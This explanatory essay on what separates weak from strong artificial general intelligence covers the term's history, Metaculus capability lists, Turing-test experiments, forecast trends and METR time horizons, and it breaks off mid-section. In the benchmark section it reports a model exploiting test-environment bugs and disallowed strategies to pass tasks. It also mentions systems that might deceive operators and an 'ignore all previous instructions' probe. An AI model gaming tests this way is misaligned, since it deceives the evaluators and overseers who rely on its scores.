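# Weak and Strong Artificial General Intelligence: Telling Them Apart After the Capability Lists Fail

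## What "weak", "strong" and "general" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to handle a wide range of cognitive tasks at about human level. Nobody has settled how wide the range must be or which humans set the level. The science writer George Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties.

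AGI falls between narrow AI and superintelligence (ASI). Narrow AI does one task or a few, such as playing chess or filtering spam. ASI is far above the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The range between them is wide enough to include both a system that can hold a passable conversation about anything and one that could replace most of an office, so people often split AGI into grades. Weak AGI is the lower grade, general but limited in how well it performs or missing some human faculties. Strong AGI is the higher grade, and proposals differ on where it begins.

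Unfortunately "weak" and "strong" already meant other things in AI, and "general" has never been very clear either.

### How AGI got its name

The founders of AI in the 1950s and 60s mostly sought humanlike general intelligence, according to Ben Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, so they had little need for the word "general". It became useful once the field narrowed. In the late 1990s, AI's most famous product was Deep Blue, a chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov and could do nothing else. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described "AGI" as an attempt by frustrated researchers to return to the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative". In Bryson's view, it divided the field into people doing meaningful work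 and people wasting their time on games, although some of the work on games later helped advance machine intelligence.

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud wanted a term for AI that could run a war economy without people. He defined it as systems at least as complex and as fast as a human brain that can acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and do the work of human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". The systems did not have to be conscious, but they had to be able to take a person's place in managing a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle. Gubrud also made a forecast that has held up fairly well, that AI would develop through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence".

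The people who made the term common had not read Gubrud. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI in about 2002, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too provocative because "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense", as MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) explains. Goertzel emailed friends for a better one, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but the book came out under that name in 2005. A conference series followed in 2006, and someone pointed out Gubrud's earlier paper only after that.

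Part of the term's appeal was that it echoed psychology, where "general intelligence" or the "g factor" is what IQ tests are supposed to measure. But psychologists still argue about whether the g factor is anything more than a pattern in test scores, and one, Alison Gopnik, told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Goertzel concedes that no real system, including a person, is general without limit, and that we can only say some systems are more general than others.

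### Weak and strong, in three senses

The philosopher John Searle distinguished "weak" from "strong" AI in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), long before anyone used the term "AGI". Weak AI is the claim that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind. Strong AI is the claim that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things. A later passage by Searle, which appears in course notes from the MIT Open Learning Library, compares the weak view to studying the weather with computer models, which can simulate a storm without producing rain.

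Searle had no objection to weak AI but attacked strong AI with a thought experiment. Searle, who knows no Chinese, is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He follows the rules to match incoming symbols with symbols to hand out, based only on their shapes. The people outside call the incoming batches "a story" and "questions", and what he hands back "answers". With good enough rules, the answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet Searle still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that Searle in the room lacks, so it understands nothing either. Some critics replied that the man is only one part, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper does understand. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

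No machine's behaviour can refute Searle's argument, whether or not the argument is sound. The man in the room passes every test of Chinese that anyone outside can set, and by the same reasoning a program could do every job in an office without understanding any of them. Searle's strong AI is therefore useless as a criterion for AGI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set it aside in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* because scientists can measure what a machine does but have no agreed method for finding out whether it is conscious.

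"Weak AI" and "strong AI" are also used loosely, including in official documents, as synonyms for narrow AI and AGI. In *A definition of AI* (2018), the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence headed a paragraph "Narrow (or weak) and general (or strong) AI" and defined a general system as one that can do most of what humans can do. This definition is based on capability, but a few lines later the group listed self-awareness, along with common sense reasoning, among the things still missing, which brought back part of Searle's meaning. The futurist Ray Kurzweil also used "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel calls AGI. Goertzel and Pennachin decided against the term, partly because of Searle's usage and partly out of courtesy, since it would imply that narrow systems are weak, even one as strong at chess as Deep Blue.

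In the graded sense, "weak" and "strong" apply only to systems that are already general. Andy Matuschak called GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it did short intellectual tasks at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager. Deep Blue was narrow AI, so it was not weak AGI, and no improvement in its chess could have made it strong AGI.

People can agree on all the facts about GPT-4 and still disagree about whether it was "weak AI", because they mean different things by "weak". If "weak" means a tool and not a mind, and Searle is right, then GPT-4 was weak and every later program will be too, however able. If "weak" means "narrow", GPT-4 was not weak, because it wrote code, summarised contracts and answered questions about history. If "weak" means a low grade of general system, GPT-4 was weak, but only because it was unreliable at many of those tasks, and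 a good enough successor would not be.

### Range and level

Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence differ along two dimensions, generality and performance level. Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can handle, and performance level is how well it does a task, usually measured against people. Musser treats the two as independent, and Morris and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that included Legg, use them as the axes of a classification with graded levels. A system can rate high on one and low on the other. A pocket calculator does long division better than any human but can't do anything outside arithmetic. The first chatbots that ran on large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) would attempt almost any task but got many wrong.

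The table puts one system in each corner. It follows Morris and colleagues, except that they classify calculators as "No AI". The table instead uses Musser's description of the calculator as superhuman but narrow, which is more useful here.

| System | Range of tasks | Level compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| SHRDLU, a program of about 1971 that obeyed typed English commands about toy blocks | Narrow | About that of an unskilled person |
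| Pocket calculator | Narrow | Above everyone, at arithmetic |
| ChatGPT in 2023 | General | About that of an unskilled person at most tasks, higher at some |
| Superintelligence (hypothetical) | General | Above everyone |

The two axes are slightly less separate than they appear in the table. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches some target level of performance, so the target has to be chosen before the range can be measured. ChatGPT in 2023 was very general if the target was what an unskilled person can do. By their estimate, it reached the level of the median skilled adult only on tasks like writing short essays and simple code.

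Much of the 2023 argument over whether AGI had arrived was about this choice. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford held that language models were already AGI because they had generality, which is the property that matters. Morris and colleagues applied a higher standard to the same models, answering that a model which attempts mathematics without being reliably correct does not yet perform well enough.

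Choosing a pass mark would not settle Goertzel's objection. In 2023, Goertzel argued that language models were still narrow AI, despite their enormous range, because they covered tasks that people had already written about on the Internet and could not apply what they had learned to really different situations. In this sense, generality means openness to new tasks, however many familiar ones a system can do. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, count eight notions of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system performs, the capacity to be trained for any task, and success on data not seen in training. A model could do very well on one of these and badly on another.

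The term "human level" is also hard to apply, because computers already multiply large numbers and solve algebra equations far better than people do. Goertzel argues that by the time one machine matches people at everything, it will be vastly superhuman at many things. A general system may therefore never be at human level in the plain sense of the words. It could be below that level at some tasks and above it at others until it catches up on the last task, when it would already be well above human level at many others.

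### What a definition is for

Research seems able to proceed without precise definitions of these terms. Goertzel points out that biologists study viruses without a crisp definition of life. But forecasts, money and rules also depend on the word AGI, and for those purposes someone eventually has to decide whether a system qualifies.

"AGI by 2030" is a prediction only if two people looking at the same evidence in 2030 would agree on whether AGI had arrived. The Effective Altruism Forum post *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* says that AGI has "no canonical operationalization", meaning no agreed observable event that would count as its arrival. Forecasters have tried to supply one by writing lists of tests, with a short list for a weak form and a harder list for a strong one. The post also says that we care about capability level, and that generality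 matters only indirectly.

The definition of AGI matters more when contracts depend on it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Under the terms that Nathan Lambert quoted in Interconnects' *AGI is what you want it to be* (2024), Microsoft's licences covered only OpenAI's pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been reached, even though OpenAI stood to gain from the decision. Lambert expected a judge or jury to end up defining AGI. They would need to ask which humans the systems must outperform, and whether "most" work means a share of jobs, hours or wages, because the charter's definition specifies neither. According to Briefly's *The Man Who Invented AGI*, the two companies made a deal in October 2025 that again depended on what happens if OpenAI achieves AGI.

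A company needs to be able to tell, preferably before release, whether a law covers its system. Mitchell noted in 2024 that some official strategies already mentioned AGI, and warned that shifting definitions could change how governments apply those strategies. The computer scientist Pei Wang, who took part in the discussions over the 2005 book, told Scientific American that writing a regulation to fit all the definitions is "simply impossible".

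Safety planners need to draw the line between weak and strong systems before those systems are in use, because safeguards that depend on a system's grade do little good if the test result comes later. Morris and colleagues expect misuse by people at the lower grades, mass job displacement at higher ones, and, near the top, systems that might deceive their operators. A single overall grade can also hide the order in which skills arrive, which Morris and colleagues note may be dangerous in itself. Their example is a system that becomes strong in chemical engineering before it is any good at ethical reasoning.

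A shared definition has not settled public debate about what counts as AGI. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, described a dispute over Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Dean Ball had claimed that it was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra and others disagreed, although both sides could refer to the same sentence in OpenAI's charter, and Cotra asked for clearer milestones. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this general problem an "illusion of consensus", in which people assume they share a meaning because the term is so familiar. They would rather the field stopped using AGI as its guiding goal and named its goals individually.

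These users do not all need the same line. Two companies can use an arbitrary line if both can tell when a system crosses it. For a safety planner, an arbitrary line could be worse than none, because it may sit well past the point where the danger starts. The boundary between weak and strong AGI could be set at a higher level of performance on the same tasks, a wider range of tasks, the removal of the last serious gap, or the ability to learn work that nobody trained the system for. A system that meets one of these criteria can fail another.

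## Two capability lists that defined weak and strong general AI

The clearest definitions of weak and strong AGI by list come from two questions on Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts into one. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) contains a short list of tests, and Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) contains a harder one. Both are capability lists, meaning that a system counts only if it passes every test. Nearly two thousand people have forecast when that will happen, but their forecasts can be reported in much broader terms than the tests. In 2023, The Decoder reported the forecast for the short list under the headline *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

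### The weak list

An early wording of the short list applied it to "an artificial general intelligence", with no mention of weakness, and the question's web address on Metaculus still has the old title. The tests are supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person. As Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) gives them, the system must:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former annual contest for chatbots. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.
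- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, or on a comparable set of questions where people score that well. In "The piano did not fit through the door because it was too wide", "it" is the piano. Change "wide" to "narrow" and "it" is the door. A reader needs to know something about pianos and doors to get both right.
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, working only from images of the pages. In 2016 that meant a score of 600 out of 800.
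- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The original SAT item also required that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams, though it allowed other mathematics problems if they were arguably distinct from the SAT. By February 2026 the question no longer included this condition. Few large language models could have met it, because they learn from a large part of the public web. Outsiders would also have had great difficulty checking the limit, because developers rarely disclose exactly what the training data contains.

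### The strong list

Barnett's list is for tasks that "at least some humans" can complete, a much looser standard than "easily completable by a typical college-educated human". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, has the full text. The system must:

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can send images and audio files as well as text. "Adversarial" means that the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants, and to unmask the machine.
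- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, when someone gives it a suitable robot body and instructions written for people.
- average at least 90% on a set of questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled. The set, usually known as MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics.
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, with the first program it submits for each. It gets no credit for producing several programs of which one works.

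The strong list has also become a little easier to satisfy. The older text required at least 75% in every MMLU subject as well as a 90% average. The copy of 15 March 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* keeps only the average, so a system could now fail one subject badly and still meet the requirement by scoring higher in others.

Probably no single person could average 90% across 57 subjects, so the claim that "some humans" can complete the tasks makes sense only if different people may take different subjects. The weak list compares a machine with one ordinary graduate, while the strong list compares it with something more like a group of specialists, including a hobbyist for the car task.

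### One system, and who decides

Both questions require a "single unified software system". A system is unified if it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress aloud while it plays the game. According to the text, this requirement is meant to exclude a set of specialist programs, one per item, cobbled together under a common name, and is not really an extra test of introspection.

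Without this clause the list would be much weaker, because specialized programs passed some items early. Researchers at Uber published Go-Explore, a program that cleared *Montezuma's Revenge*, years before any chatbot could play it. Go-Explore needed far more than 100 hours of play and could not have answered an SAT question. The clause is less clear about modern systems. A language model that plays a video game needs a harness, which is software that feeds it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The clause does not rule out a harness, but it does not specify how much of the work the harness may do before the model and harness no longer count as one system.

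A direct demonstration settles the weak question, and so does a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people dispute the case, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. Such a committee can resolve the strong question on its own, so three people could in principle declare that strong AGI had arrived even if there had been no demonstration or claim from the developer.

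In both cases, the official date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, however late the judgement comes. Weak AGI could therefore turn out to have arrived a year or two before anyone agreed that it had.

### Which systems have passed the weak items

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, counted three of the four weak items as met, with only the Atari game left, Blockchain News reported. His count fairly describes what AI could do, but it is harder to defend as a claim that the items were met as written, because different models achieved the results, under conditions that differed from those the list specifies.

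The SAT item has the best claim to have been met. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, according to OpenAI's March 2023 technical report. That was about the 89th percentile, above the required 75th. However, OpenAI supplied images only for the questions that needed them and gave GPT-4 the rest as text, while the list requires page images alone. The list also still limited SAT exams in the training data, and nobody outside OpenAI could have checked whether GPT-4 met that limit. Later models routinely read printed pages from images, and the limit has since been removed, so little remains of either objection.

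The first system to pass the Winograd item is hard to identify. Blockchain News mentions GPT-3 among the models that had met milestones. If that credit is for the Winograd item, it is generous, because OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reported just under 90% on the original schemas and less than 80% on WinoGrande, the larger and harder set that the question names as an example. GPT-4 reached 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023. Specialist models trained on that type of question had already scored above 90%, but they would have failed the "unified" clause. The general models of 2026 very likely score above 90%. Developers had largely stopped reporting the test by then, so the item went from unmet to too easy to be worth reporting, with no clear date for the change.

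### The Turing test with GPT-4.5

Whether a system passes the Turing item depends much more on how strict the test is. The best evidence is an experiment by the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. In each game, an interrogator had five minutes to exchange messages with two witnesses at once, a person and an AI system, and then said which was the person. The participants were undergraduates at the University of California San Diego in one group and workers from Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid studies, in the other. A system's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human. A perfect imitation should win about half the time, because the interrogator would be guessing.

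Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the actual human in 73% of its games, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. Both models were prompted to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games. This persona mostly answers in fewer than five words, never ends a sentence with a full stop, and does not pretend to know much about the world. The software delayed each reply by about 0.3 seconds per character to imitate typing.

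The character mattered a great deal. Without it, and with only a brief instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and LLaMa 38%, according to PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. Jones and Bergen do not think this undermines the result, since people also wrote the rules for every earlier chatbot, and a developer could train the character into the model. That seems right if the question is whether a machine can pass, but a Metaculus judge also has to decide whether the prompted character and the model that takes the SAT are the same unified system. They probably are, since they differ only by a page of instructions.

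A more serious worry is that the interrogators were easy to fool. ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, won 23% of its games. Some interrogators judged it human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI. But 23% is well below half, so the interrogators could distinguish a bad imitation from a person. Only 12% asked about knowledge or reasoning, the kind of questions Alan Turing had in mind when he proposed the test in 1950. Most relied on small talk and the witness's style. Interrogators who judged a witness human because it did not know something were among the most accurate.

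### Why the Loebner version may be harder

The Loebner Prize last ran as a traditional Turing test in 2018, and nobody ever won the silver medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forum post from 2023, reconstructs the finals' format from archived pages. Each of four judges questions every finalist alongside a human for 25 minutes. To win silver, a program must fool half the judges. The post argues that this is the hardest item on the weak list because it is the only one that pits the program against an opponent. A judge who finds a weak point can spend the rest of the 25 minutes on it.

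The medal rule is lenient in one respect. Fooling half of four judges means fooling at least two, and if a program fools each judge with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of silver is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ − 4*p*(1 − *p*)³.

At *p* = 0.73, GPT-4.5's win rate with the prompted character, the chance of taking silver is 94%. At 0.36, its win rate without the character, the chance is 45%. A perfect imitation, at 0.5, would take silver only 69% of the time and miss it otherwise through bad luck. Even ELIZA, at 0.23, would take silver in almost one contest out of four. That result is absurd, and it shows that win rates against casual interrogators do not carry over to expert ones. The role of luck in a single contest also explains why the list includes the word "reliably".

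It is unclear how much lower GPT-4.5's rate would be in front of Loebner judges. Extra time seems to make less difference than the forum post expected. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that the models also passed in 15-minute conversations in a later version of the experiment. The effect of expertise is less certain. Participants who did research on language models or used chatbots every day were no better at spotting the machine than anyone else, but Jones and Bergen did not specifically recruit experts or pay people for being right. They found that interrogators were most accurate when they said something bizarre to see the reaction, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few people thought of doing this, but a practised judge would do it in the first minute.

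So GPT-4.5 passed what most scholars regard as the standard Turing test, but it is unclear whether it was good enough for the Loebner Prize's silver medal. The same uncertainty affected Metaculus' question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), which closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous". Philosophers have not settled the matter either. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) distinguishes people who deny that language models have passed the Turing test from people who accept that they have but deny that this makes them intelligent.

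### Montezuma's Revenge

The last item on the weak list is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 video game in which an explorer climbs ladders, jumps over skulls and collects keys in an underground pyramid. It became famous among AI researchers because it gives points so rarely. A program that learns by trial and error needs some reward to learn from, and in this game it can die thousands of times before it gets any. People already know that keys open locked doors, so they know what to try first. The game was therefore a reasonable test in 2020 of whether a system could apply general knowledge to an unfamiliar task.

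In September 2026 the investor Joey Krug ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the game. It got as far as level 3, with the game paused whenever the model was reasoning.

Whether that meets the item depends on three phrases in the question. One is "real-time play", which appears in "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play". A human player has a fraction of a second to decide when to jump, while a model that can pause the game has unlimited time. But game-playing programs usually train on simulated consoles that run much faster than the original, so "equivalent" reads most naturally as a way to convert their experience into hours. If the limit is on experience, time spent paused doesn't count, so Krug's method is within the rules unless the question's author also wanted quick reactions.

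The item also requires the model to visit "all 24 rooms". Each level of the game is a pyramid of 24 rooms, but a player can finish a level without entering all of them. Reaching level 3 shows that the model could clear the pyramid twice, which is arguably harder than visiting every room once, but it does not by itself satisfy the item, so a judge would want a list of the rooms the model entered.

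The third phrase, "be able to learn", is the hardest to apply to a language model, which has probably read descriptions of the game and its solution before it starts playing. The list restricted such preparation for the SAT but did not mention it for the game, presumably because game-playing programs in 2020 were not trained on text.

Krug also had GPT-6 Astra play the puzzle game *Portal*. The model finished without human help in 24 hours, at a cost of $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. *Portal* is three-dimensional, and its puzzles are much harder than anything in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result is better evidence of whether AI can play unfamiliar video games, but it doesn't count toward any item on the list.

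### The strong items

Progress on the strong list has been even more uneven. Google reported an average of 90.0% on MMLU for Gemini Ultra in December 2023, using a method that combined 32 answers to each question. OpenAI's o1 exceeded 90% in 2024 without combining answers. Language models thus passed the item about "diverse fields of expertise" before anyone had shown that they could pass the five-minute Turing test.

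The programming item resembles the Winograd one. Models now do software work far harder than an interview question, but developers have moved on to other tests and seldom publish results on APPS. Someone would have to run that old test on a new model mainly to settle the forecast.

The 2025 experiment is only indirect evidence about the two-hour Turing test, because it used five-minute text conversations between casual participants. The strong item adds images, audio, hostile judges and almost two more hours, during which a system playing an invented teenager would have to keep its life story consistent. The item is easier than it first appears, because it requires a system that passes "reliably" but counts a single demonstration as enough.

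The remaining item, the model car, is the only one on either list that needs hands, and forecasts suggest that it accounts for much of the expected delay. In October 2025, the median forecast for a very similar conversation test, in Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), was May 2029, while the median for the whole strong list was 2033. The comparison is rough because different people answered the two questions, but something other than conversation was adding about four years to the forecast for the full list, and that is unlikely to be the multiple-choice questions.

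### The forecasts

Metaculus still listed both questions as open in the second half of 2026. The table shows the median forecast for each list, which is the date by which forecasters thought there was a 50% chance that a system would have passed.

| Forecast made in | Weak list | Strong list | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | (not yet open) | The Decoder |
| Mid-2023 | January 2026 | – | The Decoder |
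| February 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| June 2025 | February 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| September 2025 | April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| Mid-October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 | Metaculus |
| End of October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

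From 2020 to 2023 the median forecast for weak AGI moved about 25 years closer, as one would expect while language models were improving so fast. But between February 2025 and June 2026 it moved back from 2026 to the middle of 2028, even though AI systems improved a great deal in that time.

The forecast moved later partly because time passed. In June 2025 forecasters put a quarter of their probability before 20 November 2025, half before 7 February 2027 and three quarters before 4 December 2029. With straight lines drawn between those three points, about 37% of the probability fell before 20 June 2026. A forecaster who held this view and learned nothing over the year except that no system had qualified would have to discard that 37% and spread the other 63% over the future. The new median would fall where the old curve had reached about 68%, which is early in 2029. The actual median in June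 2026 was earlier, at June 2028. Waiting alone could therefore account for the whole delay in that year, and the progress of AI may even have encouraged the forecasters somewhat.

The same calculation works less well for the strong list. In February 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for that list was April 2030, with the middle half of the probability between October 2026 and April 2038. Eight months of waiting should have moved the median to about the end of 2031, but it moved to October 2033. Either forecasters must have become more pessimistic or more pessimistic people joined.

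Several other explanations are plausible. As systems got close to passing, forecasters had more reason to read the criteria closely. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a person who bet on "no" cited the Atari game and the "unified" clause, neither of which is about how capable AI is in general. It may also have become clear that no laboratory would try to meet all the criteria. A company gains little by proving that its best model can play a 1984 Atari game, and the Loebner Prize no longer exists. Some forecasters may not have updated their predictions, or may have updated them in response to disappointing model releases. The change to the SAT item cannot be the reason, because it made the list easier. The published medians do not show how much each of the other causes contributed.

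The trend reversed again in the second half of 2026. The median forecast for weak AGI moved nine months earlier, and the one for strong AGI moved more than two years earlier. The passage of time only pushes forecasts later, so forecasters had apparently seen something that impressed them.

They have also forecast how long it will take to get from weak AGI to the first superintelligence. The median answer in the second half of 2026 was 28 months. Adding that to the weak median of September 2027 gives January 2030 for superintelligence, about ten months before the median date for an AI that can pass the strong list's test of conversation, general knowledge, programming and assembling a model Ferrari. The January 2030 date is approximate, because medians from different groups of people do not add up exactly.

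## Why capability lists stop separating weak from strong

Each Metaculus list has only four items, while AGI means handling a wide range of tasks. Anyone who accepts such a list assumes that a machine that passes the four tests can also do most of what they leave out. This assumption is reasonable for people. Someone who does well at SAT mathematics, understands tricky sentences and can talk to a suspicious stranger can almost certainly also book a train, learn a card game and notice that a friend is upset. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They also tend to learn easy things before hard ones, so success at a hard task suggests they can do easier ones.

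How strongly a pass indicates that a candidate has the other abilities depends on how often candidates without them pass anyway. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to have them or lack them, and 90% of candidates who have them pass. If only 1% of the rest pass, a pass raises the odds that the candidate has them to 90 to 1. If half of the rest pass, it raises the odds only to 1.8 to 1, or a probability of about 64%. The same test can produce either result depending on who takes it, and AI systems are much closer to the second case than people are.

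### Uneven profiles

AI systems are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, and mathematics is now their clearest strength. In July 2026 several scored 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. By mid-August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions with software-checked proofs or counterexamples, as Ajeya Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026). OpenAI announced ten solved problems in one day, one of them open since 1999, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why people still refuse to call GPT-6 AGI.

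A human mathematician of that standard would usually know when to look up a fact, but AI models often guess instead. They may also be poor at organising. In January Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of being able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests by the end of the year, and a 20% chance of managing a wedding for 100. By August it was unclear whether any system could organise the party, and no system was close to managing the wedding.

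GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Few people who could solve those problems would have much trouble using those programs. The choice of tests can also decide which of two models looks better. Astra had the top score on the research group Epoch AI's index of many tests, and a record score on its mathematics part. On the software engineering part, it trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

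A model can lead the index and still be unable to do an office job. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, including the two at the top of the index. Abilities are uneven even within one occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how coding agents do the company's own research. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

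This is partly because of how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting things right, so it works best where software can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried models on work that is harder to check. METR had them design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

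Anyone writing a capability list wants items that a judge can mark without an argument, and developers want the same from training tasks. A list of easily marked items will therefore tend to come from the areas where AI is strongest, and passing it will be too little evidence of ability in other areas. Cotra makes a similar point in Planned Obsolescence about her own forecasts, which she chose partly because they were easy to specify. *Montezuma's Revenge* is an exception, since it is very easy to mark but AI has had more trouble with it than with any other weak-AGI item.

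### Tests that become targets

Forecasters can use a capability list only if it is public, which means developers can read it too. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores are a poor guide to how a model performs in use. One is data leakage, when test items get into the training data, so the model may remember the answers. Another is overfitting, when developers tune a model so closely to a test that it improves only on that test. They blame the incentives, since a top score on a popular test brings money and reputation whether or not the score is meaningful.

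The Olympiad's organisers set new problems every year, so the perfect scores of July 2026 cannot have come from memorised solutions, but they could still owe a lot to practice on decades of old problems. Human contestants practise on old problems too, but a teenager who gets that good at them has also spent a childhood learning other things. A developer can give a model a million practice problems without giving it any practice in everyday tasks such as planning a party.

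A model can also pass a test without doing the task. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and used strategies that the rules did not allow. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested the same way. METR measures models by the length of task they can complete, but it could not settle on a figure for this one. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

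GPT-5.6 Sol was an extreme case, but when METR's reviewers checked the runs that its software had marked as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, they judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. Automatic scoring is therefore not enough on long tasks, and someone has to read what the model did. METR uses both software and several human reviewers for this, which is one reason an evaluation that should take a day usually takes a week or two.

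### How often the system has to succeed

Both Metaculus lists use the word "reliably" without giving a success rate, and METR's time horizons show how much that rate matters. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has a model attempt each task six times. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it gives 80% (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Task length always means human working time, and the model is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes.

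The table gives METR's figures as of October 2026, which Metavert took from its data file.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | How many times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6 |
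| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 6 |

Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon suggests it can be given a day and a half of work, but someone who needs a task done properly four times out of five can give it only about an hour's work. The required success rate also affects which model is ahead. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50%, but a shorter one at 80%, although the margins of error overlap at both levels.

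The size of the drop depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the steepness, the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ).

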